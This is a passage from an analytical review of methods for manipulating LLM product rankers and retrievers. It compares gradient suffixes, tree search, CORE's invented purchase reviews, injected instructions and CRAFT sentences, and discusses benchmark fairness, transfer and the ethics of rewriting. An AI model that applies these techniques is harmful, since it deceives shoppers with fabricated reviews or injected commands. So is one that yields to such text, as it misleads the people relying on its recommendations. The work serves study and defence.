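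The *string-based* text is 20 tokens long. The models under test were closed, so the team used gradients to optimise the strings on the open model Llama-3.1-8B, after giving it a few sample answers to imitate. The *reasoning-based* text is an argument, from a shopper's point of view, for the order the seller wants. The *review-based* text is the same argument rewritten as a past-tense account of buying the product and comparing it with others.

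A feedback loop produces the reasoning and review texts. A generator model drafts the text, the ranker orders the list with the draft included, and an optimiser model compares the result with the desired order and revises the draft. The loop ends when the two orders are similar enough or the budget runs out. Unlike tree search, it does not branch into alternative drafts.

By default, the model under test played all three roles, so GPT-4o, for example, ranked texts that it had written and revised itself. The results for reasoning and review texts therefore show what a seller can achieve by querying the model that will rank the product. Only the string results involve transfer from another model. Using a different model as generator or optimiser made little difference. When Jin and colleagues tried this, the share of targets in first place fell by at most 8.5 percentage points.

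ProductBench was built for the evaluation from Amazon search results. It covers 15 categories with 200 products each, and includes the top ten listings from a search for each product. The target was always the last of the ten listings. The table gives the share of targets that reached first place in the home and kitchen category.

| Ranker | String | Reasoning | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
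| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| Claude 4 | 34.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| Grok-3 | 30.5% | 77.0% | 78.5% |

Across all categories, the best type of text put 80.3% of targets first and 91.4% in the top five. Jin and colleagues write that GPT-4o responded more to reasoning texts, but review texts did slightly better on it in most categories. Which of the two is used seems to matter much less than using either instead of a string.

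The size of the effect is harder to judge because of the baseline. Jin and colleagues report that without an edit, 0.0% of targets reached the top five, for every model and category. They attribute this to the models following the order of the search results, but they also describe the baseline as the original ranking. If that means Amazon's order, the targets are outside the top five by definition because they are listed tenth, and the 0.0% does not measure how the models rank the unedited description. In C-SEO Bench, position strongly affected rankings but did not completely determine them, so an exact zero across thousands of lists is surprising.

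The comparison with rival methods is also unequal. The tree search, StealthRank, RAF and GCG texts were generated with Llama-3.1-8B and then transferred to the closed models, while CORE used feedback from those models for its reasoning and review texts. Tree search put 34% of targets first on GPT-4o this way, but it could have queried GPT-4o directly, as CORE did. Under similar conditions, CORE's strings put 33.0% of targets first on GPT-4o, close to the 32.5% for the earlier GCG strings.

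In another test, three competing products each had a different type of added text. The product with the string usually ranked last. Which of the other two won often depended on their order in the prompt. On GPT-4o, the product with the review text won 73.5% of the time when it came first in the prompt and the one with the reasoning text came third, but only 26.5% when the two were swapped. So a text that nearly always wins against unedited rivals can lose most of its advantage when a rival also has added text.

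The project page for *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search* links to TopCited.AI, an optimisation platform built from this research. The method is already moving into practice, so the researchers may have an interest in the method's reputation.

### Where does improvement end and manipulation begin?

Puerto and colleagues call their rewrites *white-hat*, the search industry's term for accepted methods, partly because they change only pages that the content's creator owns. But ownership alone can't distinguish these rewrites from the methods they class as *black-hat*, such as adding a GCG string, because a seller who does that also edits only the seller's own page.

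The content of an edit is a better guide to whether it is acceptable. Suppose the ColdBrew Master's description leaves out its five-year warranty. The seller could add the warranty, call the machine the finest on the market, or invent a test in which it beat its rivals. Almost everyone would accept adding the warranty and reject inventing the test. Praise and text that makes no claim are harder to classify.

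One option is to allow persuasive text but prohibit false claims. Buyers know to discount a seller's praise, but they can't discount a lie that looks like a fact. Platforms can check factual claims without guessing at motives. The rule also fits the ranker's task, since honest text is supposed to inform the choice of the best item, according to *SCI-Defense* (2026). The rewriting prompts in *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) apply a version of this rule by forbidding invented quotations, fabricated sources and unverifiable numbers.

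This standard would probably exclude some rewrites that researchers label white-hat. A model that has to add statistics to a product description usually has only that description to work from, so it must recall any new figure from its training data or make it up. The standard would certainly exclude CORE's review texts, because they describe purchases that nobody made. But it would permit an injected instruction, since a command to rank a product first can't be true or false.

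Another option is to judge text by its purpose. The detector that Nimase and colleagues use checks whether a description contains material meant to influence a ranking system instead of informing a buyer. The argument for this test is that such material improves the seller's ranking without helping the buyer. The test rules out injected instructions, garbled strings and perhaps empty praise. There is some evidence that language models do rank products higher for such material. Adding quotations and statistics raised products' rankings on every language model in GEO-BENCH, but lowered them on a conventional relevance model that scores each item against the query. The relevance model is not a reliable judge of usefulness either, and Nimase and colleagues leave that question to human assessors.

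Readers can't tell a text's purpose from its wording alone, since a seller may write the same superlative for shoppers or for the ranker. LLM guidance is openly written for machines, but an accurate summary in it can help shoppers as well as the ranker.

The strictest view treats every edit made to improve rank as manipulation, even a true one, because a ranking should depend on the products and not on how well their pages are written. One seller can rise only if another falls. Once sellers have rewritten their pages, buyers may be no better off, while sellers who can't afford the work have fallen behind. But this rule would also forbid a seller from mentioning a machine's warranty, so a customer who asked for a machine with a long warranty would get a worse answer.

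Jin and colleagues make nearly the opposite case. They argue that search engines already rank small businesses and independent creators low, and that language models largely keep that order, so an edit can correct an existing disadvantage. This would be a good defence of a method that helped good products more than bad ones. But large brands can use CORE too, and it put about 80% of its targets first even though they were chosen only because they were last on the list.

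Rewritten product text is better judged by both its truth and its usefulness to the buyer than by either alone. A true warranty claim meets both criteria, while an injected instruction tells the buyer nothing and an invented review is false. Whether fluent praise without evidence is acceptable remains disputed, and platforms can't easily ban it without also penalising ordinary advertising. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) describes resistance to the malicious use of such rewriting as an open problem.

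## Which methods are strongest when tested under the same conditions?

The published success rates come from tests with different products, prompts, rankers and starting ranks, so they can't show which method is strongest. Nimase and colleagues built GEO-BENCH to remove these differences, and tested 15 methods on the same 729 target items. (It has no connection with the older GEO-bench, a set of queries with which Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues measured how visible web pages are in generated answers.)

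### Fifteen methods, 729 targets and one prompt

GCG strings, StealthRank and RAF use gradients. Tree search and the Zero-Shot suffix, which a model writes in a single call, are black-box methods. The other ten methods are the rewriting styles that Puerto and colleagues tested in C-SEO Bench.

Each method could change only the target's description. Llama-3.1-8B was the main ranker, and the team optimised the gradient suffixes using its weights. The same model wrote the suffixes for both black-box methods, so neither used a stronger model. GPT-4o-mini wrote the rewrites.

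Every test used one ranking prompt, which asked for all the items in order. The team ran the original list and the edited list in the same ten random orders and compared the target's median rank in each.

The items come from five datasets. Ragroll, a shortened version of RAGDOLL, supplies 399 products in 50 lists. RewriteToRank supplies 200 products in 20 lists, and C-SEO Bench supplies 60 items in six lists, including news and debate articles. LLM Rank Optimizer supplies 40 products and STSData supplies 30. Ragroll's lists have seven or eight items, and all the others have ten. Every item is the target once. Nimase and colleagues averaged the gains within each dataset and then gave the five datasets equal weight.

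### Gains on the main ranker

The table shows the normalised rank gain (NRG) on Llama-3.1-8B with its 95% interval. Multiplying the NRG by nine gives the number of places gained in a ten-item list. The last column shows the share of targets that the edit moved from a lower place to first.

| Method | NRG | 95% interval | Places in a list of ten | Moved to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG string (30 targets only) | 0.013 | 0.000 to 0.022 | 0.1 | 0% |
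| RAF | 0.026 | 0.016 to 0.036 | 0.2 | 6% |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.012 to 0.051 | 0.3 | 10% |
| Single-call suffix | 0.053 | 0.043 to 0.064 | 0.5 | 7% |
| LLM guidance | 0.079 | 0.060 to 0.105 | 0.7 | 15% |
| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.073 to 0.094 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 0.077 to 0.105 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Citations | 0.098 | 0.083 to 0.114 | 0.9 | 12% |
| Quotations | 0.105 | 0.090 to 0.120 | 0.9 | 15% |
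| Content improvement | 0.125 | 0.091 to 0.157 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Tree search (TAP) | 0.179 | 0.157 to 0.200 | 1.6 | 24% |

The other four rewriting styles, such as simpler language and more technical terms, gained between −0.01 and 0.02.

Tree search, the best method, raised its targets by 1.6 places on average, a little over a third of the roughly 4.5 places that the average target could rise. The averages combine large jumps with many edits that did little or nothing. Content improvement, for example, raised its targets by only about one place on average but moved more than a fifth of them to the top.

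The figure for GCG strings is not comparable with the others because the released code produced valid strings only for STSData, where no method gained more than 0.063. On that dataset's 30 products, content improvement gained 0.052, tree search 0.050, RAF and the single-call suffix 0.020 each, and the GCG strings 0.013. The GCG strings were still the weakest of these methods, but by at most about a third of a ranking position. Nimase and colleagues also ran the GCG search for 500 steps, a quarter as many as Kumar and Lakkaraju used.

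### Which differences are reliable?

The 729 targets come from only 83 lists, three of them in STSData. Targets in the same list are not independent, because they share a query, competitors and an original ranking. To calculate their intervals, Nimase and colleagues therefore drew whole lists at random from each dataset, with replacement, recomputed the average gain, and repeated this 5,000 times.

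They then compared every pair among 24 versions of the methods, including versions with other attacker or rewriter models, for a total of 276 comparisons. If no two versions really differed, about 14 comparisons would still appear significant at the 5% level. To correct for this, they used the *Holm procedure*, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/276, the second with 0.05/275, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. After this correction, 160 of the 276 differences were significant.

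Tree search, which uses the ranker's feedback, gained 0.125 more than the single-call suffix (interval 0.108 to 0.144), so the benefit of that feedback is not due to chance. Content improvement gained 0.094 more than StealthRank, and five of the six rewrites in the table beat both StealthRank and RAF after the correction.

Tree search's lead over content improvement was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference was 0.054, with an interval of 0.019 to 0.096, which implies a p-value of about 0.006. That would normally count as significant, but after 160 differences had passed, the next p-value had to be below 0.05/116, or about 0.0004. The evidence for the single-call suffix's lead over StealthRank is weaker still, with an interval that starts at zero. StealthRank and RAF also do not differ clearly.

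### How the weighting changes the results

The gains vary greatly between datasets, so the averages depend on how much weight each dataset gets.

| Dataset (targets) | Tree search | Content improvement | Single-call suffix | StealthRank | RAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragroll (399) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| RewriteToRank (200) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| C-SEO Bench (60) | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
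| LLM Rank Optimizer (40) | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| STSData (30) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Mean, equal weight per dataset | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Mean, equal weight per target | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

RAF's average gain changes the most with the weighting. It is (0.18 + 0.02 − 0.06 − 0.03 + 0.02) / 5 = 0.026 when each dataset counts equally. When each target counts equally, Ragroll makes up 55% of the average and RAF's gain rises to 0.097. RAF then ranks above the single-call suffix and LLM guidance but remains below tree search and the other five rewrites in the first table.

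An average that weights datasets equally counts one STSData product as much as 13 Ragroll products, although STSData has only three lists. An average that weights targets equally mostly measures performance on Ragroll. Neither average describes RAF well, because RAF works on Ragroll but has almost no effect, or a negative one, on the other datasets.

Tree search is the best method on average under both weightings, but its lead over content improvement, the best rewrite, is statistically secure only when targets are weighted equally, which lets Ragroll dominate. Under that weighting, the lead is 0.066, with an interval of 0.045 to 0.086, and it passes the Holm correction.

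### Tree search knew the prompt

Tree search had an advantage over the other methods because it tested its drafts on Llama-3.1-8B with the same ranking prompt as the final test, and so could select wording that suited that prompt. The gradient methods had access to the model's weights, but each optimised its suffixes for the prompt in its own released code. RAF's search, for example, is designed to make the model begin a list in the JSON data format, whereas the test required an ordinary numbered list. Nimase and colleagues call this test condition *prompt transfer*.

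This condition is realistic, but the results therefore do not show that gradient methods are weak when the attacker knows the prompt. Nimase and colleagues write that optimising a gradient suffix on the deployed prompt would test this directly, but they did not do so. They also suggest optimising over many prompts at once, much as Kumar and Lakkaraju optimised over many product orders.

We also don't know how well tree search would do under an unfamiliar prompt, because the final test used the same prompt as the search. The test did use ten new orders, and 78% of the targets that reached first place during the search stayed there.

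The comparison between gradient suffixes and rewrites is fairer in this respect, because both were produced without access to the prompt. The rewrites gained more, even though they were produced without the model's weights or any feedback. Nimase and colleagues conclude that persuasive content carries over to a new prompt better than optimised tokens do.

The rewrites had other advantages, though. They could replace the whole description, while the gradient methods could add only a short suffix. They were also written by GPT-4o-mini, and the results for some styles depend heavily on which model writes them. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote them instead, the gain from LLM guidance fell from 0.079 to 0.032. The gain from content improvement fell less, from 0.125 to 0.108, and the authoritative style did slightly better than with GPT-4o-mini.

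### One set of texts, two evaluation scripts

The same StealthRank texts gained 0.25 on average under the method's own evaluation script but only 0.05 under the shared protocol. In a ten-item list, those gains are about 2.3 places and less than half a place.

| Dataset | StealthRank's own script | Shared protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Ragroll | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| STSData | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| LLM Rank Optimizer | 0.26 | 0.04 |
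| C-SEO Bench | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| RewriteToRank | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The size of the drop varies widely by dataset. The two scripts give nearly the same results on RewriteToRank, where the texts had little effect under either, and their results differ most on STSData, one of the two datasets in the StealthRank paper.

Nimase and colleagues did not separate the possible causes of the drop. One possible cause is taking the median over ten orders, which could lower a score considerably even if the ranker behaved identically. Suppose a target ranks eighth in all ten orders before the edit, then ranks first in four orders and stays eighth in the other six. Its mean rank improves by 2.8 places, but its median rank is still 8, so the shared protocol records no gain. A script that tests each product in a single random order would report an average gain of about 2.8 places over many such products. Both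 results are correct, but the median improves only if the edit works in about half the orders or more.

StealthRank's gain of 0.25 under its own script is higher than tree search's 0.18 under the shared protocol, but the two aren't directly comparable. Nimase and colleagues did not score tree search with StealthRank's script, which might produce larger gains for every method. A gradient method may still be able to compete when the prompt suits it, since StealthRank beat tree search on Llama-3.1-8B in its own paper. The shared protocol also uses only one prompt, and the methods might rank differently with another.

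### Computing costs

Nimase and colleagues used about 300 GPU hours to optimise suffixes for tree search, compared with 400 for RAF and 430 for StealthRank, so more computing does not explain tree search's lead. For each target, StealthRank made 2,000 updates, each requiring a backward pass through the model. RAF made 300 steps with 512 candidate tokens in each, or about 154,000 trials. Tree search used an average of 74 rankings from the ranker.

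Yin and colleagues tested several of the same methods on Qwen3-8B and found a much larger difference in running time. On an H100 GPU, one query took about 18 minutes with GCG, 28 with StealthRank and 40 with RAF. Tree search and CORE took little more than a minute per query (about four hours for 200 queries). Part of this difference arose because the team used a faster inference program for tree search and CORE than for the gradient methods.

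The remaining methods need almost no compute. A rewrite or a single-call suffix takes one request to a language model, and copying a fixed injected instruction doesn't require a model.

### Tests that include injected instructions

GEO-BENCH has no separate category for injected instructions, so its results do not rank all the main families of methods. The rules limited tree search to ordinary product copy but set no such limit on the gradient methods. One printed StealthRank suffix, for a blender, ends with a request to promote the product.

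The study by Yin and colleagues comes closest to a full comparison. They applied an injected instruction, CORE's review and reasoning texts, tree search and the three gradient methods to the same Amazon product listings. Qwen3-8B served as both the ranker, which put ten products in order, and the recommender, which named the best three. In the results below, the list of candidates was fixed, so the edited listing always reached the model. The first two columns give the target's average rank after the edit, by starting position. The last two show how often a target that started in tenth place reached the top three when the model ranked the products and when it recommended directly from the same ten.

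| Method | Rank after the edit, from tenth | Rank after the edit, from sixth | Ranker's top three | Recommender's three choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 3.8 | 3.7 | 66% | 11% |
| CORE, review | 4.1 | 3.2 | 62% | 30% |
| CORE, reasoning | 4.4 | 3.3 | 59% | 31% |
| Tree search (TAP) | 4.6 | 3.8 | 58% | 78% |
| StealthRank | 9.3 | 6.2 | 3% | 1% |
| RAF | 9.3 | 6.3 | 2% | 2% |
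| GCG string | 9.4 | 6.7 | 2% | 1% |

The first four methods had similar effects on the ranker, and which one worked best depended on the starting position. The instruction did best from tenth place, and CORE's review text did best from sixth.

The gradient methods appear to have raised targets that started in tenth place, the last position, by more than half a place. Any disturbance of the ranking would have produced some gain there, because an item in last place cannot fall. Targets that started in sixth place, where they could also fall, ended slightly lower under all three methods.

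Yin and colleagues optimised these suffixes on Qwen3-8B itself, but to influence a recommender's answer rather than a ranker's order. The suffixes failed with the ranker, which this mismatch could explain, but they also failed when the products went directly to the recommender, a setting closer to the task they were optimised for. This is some evidence that optimising for the wrong prompt does not fully explain their weakness in GEO-BENCH, though the prompts used in the optimisation may still have differed from the recommender's. Yin and colleagues also ran the GCG and StealthRank searches for half the usual number of iterations.

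The last two columns show how much the results depend on the task given to the model. Both tests used the same model, products and texts, with the target in the same place in the prompt, but the injected instruction was the best of the seven methods with the ranker and well behind tree search and CORE with the recommender. Its text redefines relevance, which probably suits a request to rank items by relevance better than a request for shopping advice. Tree search did even better with the recommender than with the ranker.

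The order changed again when the edited listings also had to pass through retrieval. The recommender then chose the target in 54% of cases with CORE's reasoning text, 47% with its review text, 40% with tree search and 15% with the injected instruction. None of the gradient methods exceeded 2%.

This study does not fully isolate the effect of instructions. Its version of tree search could write commands to the model, unlike GEO-BENCH's version, so two of the methods may have used the same kind of text. All the results also come from a single model.

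*SafeGEO* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions with other kinds of misleading text more directly. It used 600 shopping requests and, for each, three products that were not the best choice. GPT-5.5 wrote several versions of a seller's page for each product, all with the same ten-line layout. The truthful version stated the product's main drawback. Others left it out, added popularity claims or addressed the AI system directly. The pages were almost the same length, so longer text cannot explain the results. The table shows how often the product reached the model's top three.

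| Seller's page | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B | Devstral Small 2 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful version | 3% | 8% | 13% |
| Text addressed to the AI | 76% | 81% | 96% |
| Selective comparison with rivals | 84% | 82% | 92% |
| Emphasis on popularity | 79% | 73% | 89% |
| All seven techniques combined | 80% | 76% | 96% |

Text addressed to the AI had no consistent advantage. It did worse than the selective comparison on Gemma, slightly worse on Qwen and slightly better on Devstral. It also used headings and repeated search terms to make the product more prominent, so the instruction alone does not explain its results. Combining all seven techniques did not reliably help either.

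These gains are measured on a different scale from those in GEO-BENCH, though they look far larger. Wen and colleagues chose products that rarely reached the top three with a truthful page, and counted any place in the top three as a success. GEO-BENCH includes items that already rank well and measures how far each one moves. SafeGEO also doesn't test gradient methods or tree search, so it can't complete the ranking of methods.

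### A proposed common standard

The position paper *Humanity's Last Choice*, published in October 2026 by a group that includes several of SafeGEO's authors, sets out what a fair comparison would require. It describes each method as a search for the edit that makes an item most visible:

r* = arg max J_M(q, r(x)), with r(x) in C(x)

Here x is the original text, q is the user's request and r is a way of editing the text. J_M measures how visible the edited item is in model M's answer, and C(x) is the set of edited texts that the rules allow. Two search methods are comparable only if they have the same C(x), feedback from the model and computing budget.

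GEO-BENCH fixes q, M and the measure of rank, but other conditions vary. The gradient methods could add about 30 tokens, tree search could add up to 60 words, and the rewriters could change the entire text. Only tree search received feedback from the test prompt. The benchmark therefore compares complete methods as a seller might use them, and does not show which search algorithm would perform best under the same constraints.

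The proposal separates three kinds of comparison. A test of editing strategies would have one model make every kind of edit. A test of search methods would hold the permitted edits, feedback and budget constant. A test of rankers would either give every ranker the same edited texts or run the same search separately against each ranker. The proposal also treats instructions inside an item as a separate category, so a benchmark would have to state whether it had tested them.

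Benchmark designers would also have to decide in advance how to score failed attempts. This choice would affect the result for GCG strings, which gained 0.013 on STSData but produced no valid text for the other four datasets. If each failure counted as a gain of zero, their average gain across the five datasets would be about 0.003.

*Humanity's Last Choice* contains no experiments with models, so it does not fill the gap in GEO-BENCH. That would require testing gradient suffixes, tree search and injected instructions on more than one ranker, with the same length limit and the same knowledge of the prompt.

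## Does text optimised on one model work on another?

A seller can run a gradient search on an open model, but the shop's ranker is usually a different model and often a closed one. The search is only worth running if its text transfers. If G(s, v) is the average gain on victim model v from text optimised on source model s, the share of the gain that transfers is

G(s, v) / G(s, s)

A share of 1 means that the text works as well on the victim as on the source.

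### RAF's transfer test

Xing and colleagues used RAF and StealthRank to optimise suffixes for the STSData cameras on Llama-3.1-8B, then tested them on four other rankers. The table gives mean ranks in lists of ten. The share kept is the fraction of the improvement in rank that remains on the new model, assuming that a camera would average rank 5.5 without an edit. For Mistral-7B, it is (5.5 − 3.49) / (5.5 − 3.37), or about 94%.

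| Ranker | RAF text from Llama | Share of gain kept | RAF text optimised on this ranker | StealthRank text from Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (source) | 3.37 | – | 3.37 | 5.20 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.49 | 94% | 2.54 | 5.78 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.92 | 74% | 3.82 | 6.71 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.32 | 102% | 4.03 | 5.26 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.76 | none | – | 5.95 |

RAF's text keeps most or all of its gain on the three open models. On Vicuna, text optimised on Llama did better than text optimised on Vicuna itself, so the choice of source model can matter more than whether it matches the target model. On Mistral, a seller with access to the weights would have gained almost a full place more by optimising on Mistral itself. These are averages for one product category, without error bars, so differences of a tenth of a place mean little.

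StealthRank had gained only 0.3 places on Llama, so it had little gain to lose on another model, which weakens Xing and colleagues' conclusion that it overfits to the source model. Its rank of 6.71 on DeepSeek is much worse than the supposed baseline of 5.5. Text optimised directly on DeepSeek also did much worse than that baseline, with ranks of 6.10 for StealthRank and 6.52 for the GCG strings. DeepSeek may leave products out of its lists, which would put the true baseline above 5.5 and make RAF's 74% an underestimate.

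The result on GPT-5.1 matters most to a seller, and it shows no gain. Xing and colleagues write that natural-sounding text keeps "partial effectiveness" on the closed model, but a mean rank of 5.76 is slightly worse than 5.5. They seem to base this phrase on RAF's lead of 0.19 places over StealthRank, which they call small. They also say they do not claim that RAF reliably manipulates closed rankers, and they regard such attacks as an open problem.

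The paper reports no run of GPT-5.1 on unedited descriptions, so the model's baseline is unknown. If GPT-5.1 left out two cameras each time and each counted as rank 11, the baseline would be an average rank of 5.8, and RAF's text would have had almost no effect. If it left out three, the baseline would be 6.1, and the text would have improved the average rank by about a third of a place. A small gain is possible, but the experiment gives no evidence of one.

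### The same texts on four language models

In GEO-BENCH, Nimase and colleagues ran the control missing here by having each ranker order both the original and the edited lists, so every gain is measured from that ranker's own baseline. They took the texts from their main tests on Llama-3.1-8B and scored them on three more language models and a *cross-encoder*, a smaller model that scores each item against the query separately. The language models all received the same ranking prompt. The table shows normalised rank gains.

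| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 0.179 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.160 | 0.129 |
| Content improvement | 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.279 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| Quotations | 0.105 | 0.071 | 0.177 | 0.143 | −0.103 |
| Citations | 0.098 | 0.070 | 0.172 | 0.144 | 0.004 |
| Statistics | 0.090 | 0.048 | 0.149 | 0.106 | −0.029 |
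| Authoritative tone | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.051 |
| LLM guidance | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.146 | 0.085 | 0.288 |
| Single-call suffix | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.135 |
| StealthRank | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.115 |
| RAF | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.046 |

Tree search chose its texts using only Llama's rankings. Their gain was 89% as large on Qwen as on Llama, 104% as large on Mistral and 54% as large on GPT-4o-mini. The gradient suffixes gained at most 0.034 on any language model, or about 0.3 places in a list of ten. Texts from StealthRank's unmodified code, which uses the wrong chat template for Llama-3.1, gained slightly more, up to 0.058 on Qwen.

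The gradient suffixes barely worked even on Llama, so these results don't show that they fail to transfer. StealthRank kept 110% of its gain on GPT-4o-mini and 16% on Mistral, but both figures are ratios of gains near zero and are mostly noise.

RAF's results on Mistral do conflict. In the RAF paper, its text put cameras at an average rank of 3.49, a gain of about 0.22, but in GEO-BENCH it gained only 0.005. GEO-BENCH has more products and a different prompt, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the difference. In a small GEO-BENCH test in the other direction, RAF suffixes optimised on Vicuna gained 0.013 on Llama across three datasets. Suffixes optimised on Llama itself gained about 0.057 on the same datasets, with each weighted equally, so by this measure less than a quarter of the gain transferred.

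Tree search's text can also lose some of its gain on a new ranker either because it was tuned to Llama or because the new ranker is harder to move. The rewrites help to separate these effects because they weren't tuned to any ranker. The six rewrites in the table gained an average of 0.097 on Llama, 0.110 on Qwen, 0.170 on Mistral and 0.066 on GPT-4o-mini. On GPT-4o-mini, the rewrites therefore kept 69% of their Llama gain, while tree search kept 54%. Most of tree search's loss there is probably because GPT-4o-mini is harder to move.

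Tree search appeared to lose none of its effect on Mistral, but the rewrites gained 76% more there than on Llama. Relative to the rewrites, tree search lost, by a rough estimate, about a fifth of its effect on Qwen and GPT-4o-mini and two-fifths on Mistral. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the rewrites, so if it favours its own style, the estimated loss on that ranker is too high.

### Why the order of methods carries over and the size of the gains does not

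Nimase and colleagues ordered 15 versions of the methods by their gain on each of the four language models, then compared the orders. The *Spearman correlation*, which is 1 when two orders agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.84 and 0.94 for each pair of models. The gains still differed in size, with content improvement gaining 3.4 times as much on Mistral as on GPT-4o-mini.

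The two findings are compatible because the Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the methods, not on the size of their gains. If every method gained half as much on one ranker as on another, the correlation would still be 1. Added text can therefore affect one language model's rankings much more than another's, even when the same kinds of text have the largest effect on both.

Part of the agreement is also easy to achieve, because any ranker that responds to the effective methods will place the same six of the 15 versions near the bottom. These six, which include rewrites for fluency, simple language, technical terms and unusual words, gain almost nothing on Llama and little on the other language models. Among the nine versions that gain at least 0.05 on Llama, the correlations calculated from the published gains run from about 0.5 to 0.9. The lowest is between Qwen and GPT-4o-mini.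 LLM guidance, for example, is fourth of the nine on GPT-4o-mini but seventh on Qwen.

A seller could therefore use an open model to rule out methods that don't work, but couldn't reliably use it to predict which of two good methods will do better on the shop's ranker, or how many places a product will move up.

### Why a cross-encoder disagrees

The correlations between the cross-encoder and the language models were only 0.17 to 0.59. Quotations and statistics lowered the target's rank on the cross-encoder. LLM guidance gained more on the cross-encoder than any other method did on any ranker. Nimase and colleagues point out that LLM guidance adds a summary repeating the product type, which makes the text match the query more closely. StealthRank's garbled suffixes gained 0.115, possibly for a similar reason, since they often repeat words such as "blender".

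*SCI-Defense* suggests that its rhetoric can sway language models, but not lexical or learned rankers, because language models take in the full text of the candidates. This could explain the difference from keyword formulas, but not from cross-encoders, which also process the whole text. The task probably matters more. When a GEO-BENCH query is for a blender, every item on the list is a blender, so a model trained to judge relevance can only reward the item that looks most like a description of a blender. A language model asked for the best product needs some other basis for its choice, such as a quotation from a satisfied expert.

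### Sentences trained on one ranker

Cross-encoders and language models respond to some of the same text all the same. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, tested this with CRAFT, a method that trains a language model to write one sentence that raises a document for a known query. The training uses rankings from a single cross-encoder, MiniLM, in three stages:

1. A language model drafts a sentence and adds it to a low-ranked document. MiniLM ranks the result, and the language model revises the sentence up to five times.
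2. The researchers keep the sentences that raised their documents most and fine-tune a second language model to write similar ones.
3. They train it further on pairs of sentences, of which only one reached the top ten, so that it learns to prefer the successful kind.

Once trained, the model writes its sentence in one attempt, without querying any ranker. The main test targeted web search passages that MiniLM ranked 51st to 100th. The table shows how many reached the top ten or top fifty on MiniLM and on four rankers not used in training. The last column gives results for Brittle-BERT, an older method that inserts a short sequence of optimised tokens.

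| Ranker | Type | CRAFT, top 10 | CRAFT, top 50 | Brittle-BERT, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM (source for CRAFT) | Cross-encoder | 44.5% | 95.8% | 12.9% |
| DistilRoBERTa | Cross-encoder | 43.1% | 89.6% | 16.1% |
| ELECTRA | Cross-encoder | 43.1% | 92.1% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Embedding model | 27.6% | 84.6% | 6.2% |
| RankLLM | Language model | 19.0% | 62.2% | 0.6% |

CRAFT transferred almost completely to the other cross-encoders, but on RankLLM it kept a little over two-fifths of its top-ten rate. On TREC 2019 queries, its top-ten rate fell from 79.5% on MiniLM to 41.1% on RankLLM. CRAFT transferred less well for documents that started much further down the ranking. On the first collection, it lifted 22.2% of these into MiniLM's top ten but only 5.6% into RankLLM's.

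The targets were chosen using MiniLM's ranking, so some may have started higher or lower on the other rankers. PRADA, a weak method that replaces individual words, provides a rough control for this. It left the documents about where they were on RankLLM, with only 0.3% in the top ten afterwards, so few of CRAFT's successes on RankLLM can have started in the top ten.

Bigdeli and colleagues attribute the smaller effect on RankLLM to the greater robustness of language models. Another possibility is that the effect weakens as the target model becomes less similar to the one used for training, since it was also smaller on the embedding model than on the cross-encoders. Training a version of CRAFT on a language model and testing it on MiniLM would distinguish between these explanations. If language models are more robust, the resulting sentences should have a larger effect on MiniLM than on the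 language model used in training.

Brittle-BERT's tokens worked about equally well on all three cross-encoders but had almost no effect on RankLLM. CRAFT's fluent sentences transferred to RankLLM much better, but they also had an advantage unrelated to fluency. Each sentence in CRAFT's training data had to include at least five key terms from the query and its top-ranked documents, and any relevance ranker should score text with those terms higher.

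### Tokens optimised without the query

CRAFT requires the query, which a seller often doesn't know. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to find ten tokens that would affect a document's retrieval for any query on its topic, without access to the victim model. Their main aim was to hide documents rather than promote them, and they attacked retrievers, not rankers.

They used Qwen-1.5-4B as the source model. If d′ is the document with the added tokens, g is the source model's embedding and X is a possible query on the document's topic, the search looks for

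minimise over d′: max_X sim(g(d′), g(X))

The inner maximum selects the query that best matches the document, and the search changes the added tokens to weaken that match. Since nobody can list every query, a language model writes a small sample. One GCG search then changes the ten added tokens to move the document away from these queries, while a second changes the queries to move them back towards the document. Tokens that keep the document away from the queries even as the queries change should also work against queries the attacker never saw.

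The table shows *recall at 50*, the share of relevant documents that reach the top fifty, averaged over four subjects.

| Retriever | Original | After the edit | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.442 | 0.375 | 15% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.396 | 0.354 | 11% |
| Jina-v3 | 0.434 | 0.408 | 6% |
| SFR-Mistral | 0.428 | 0.405 | 5% |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 0.419 | 0.399 | 5% |
| Granite-R2 | 0.334 | 0.323 | 3% |
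| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.333 | 0.329 | 1% |

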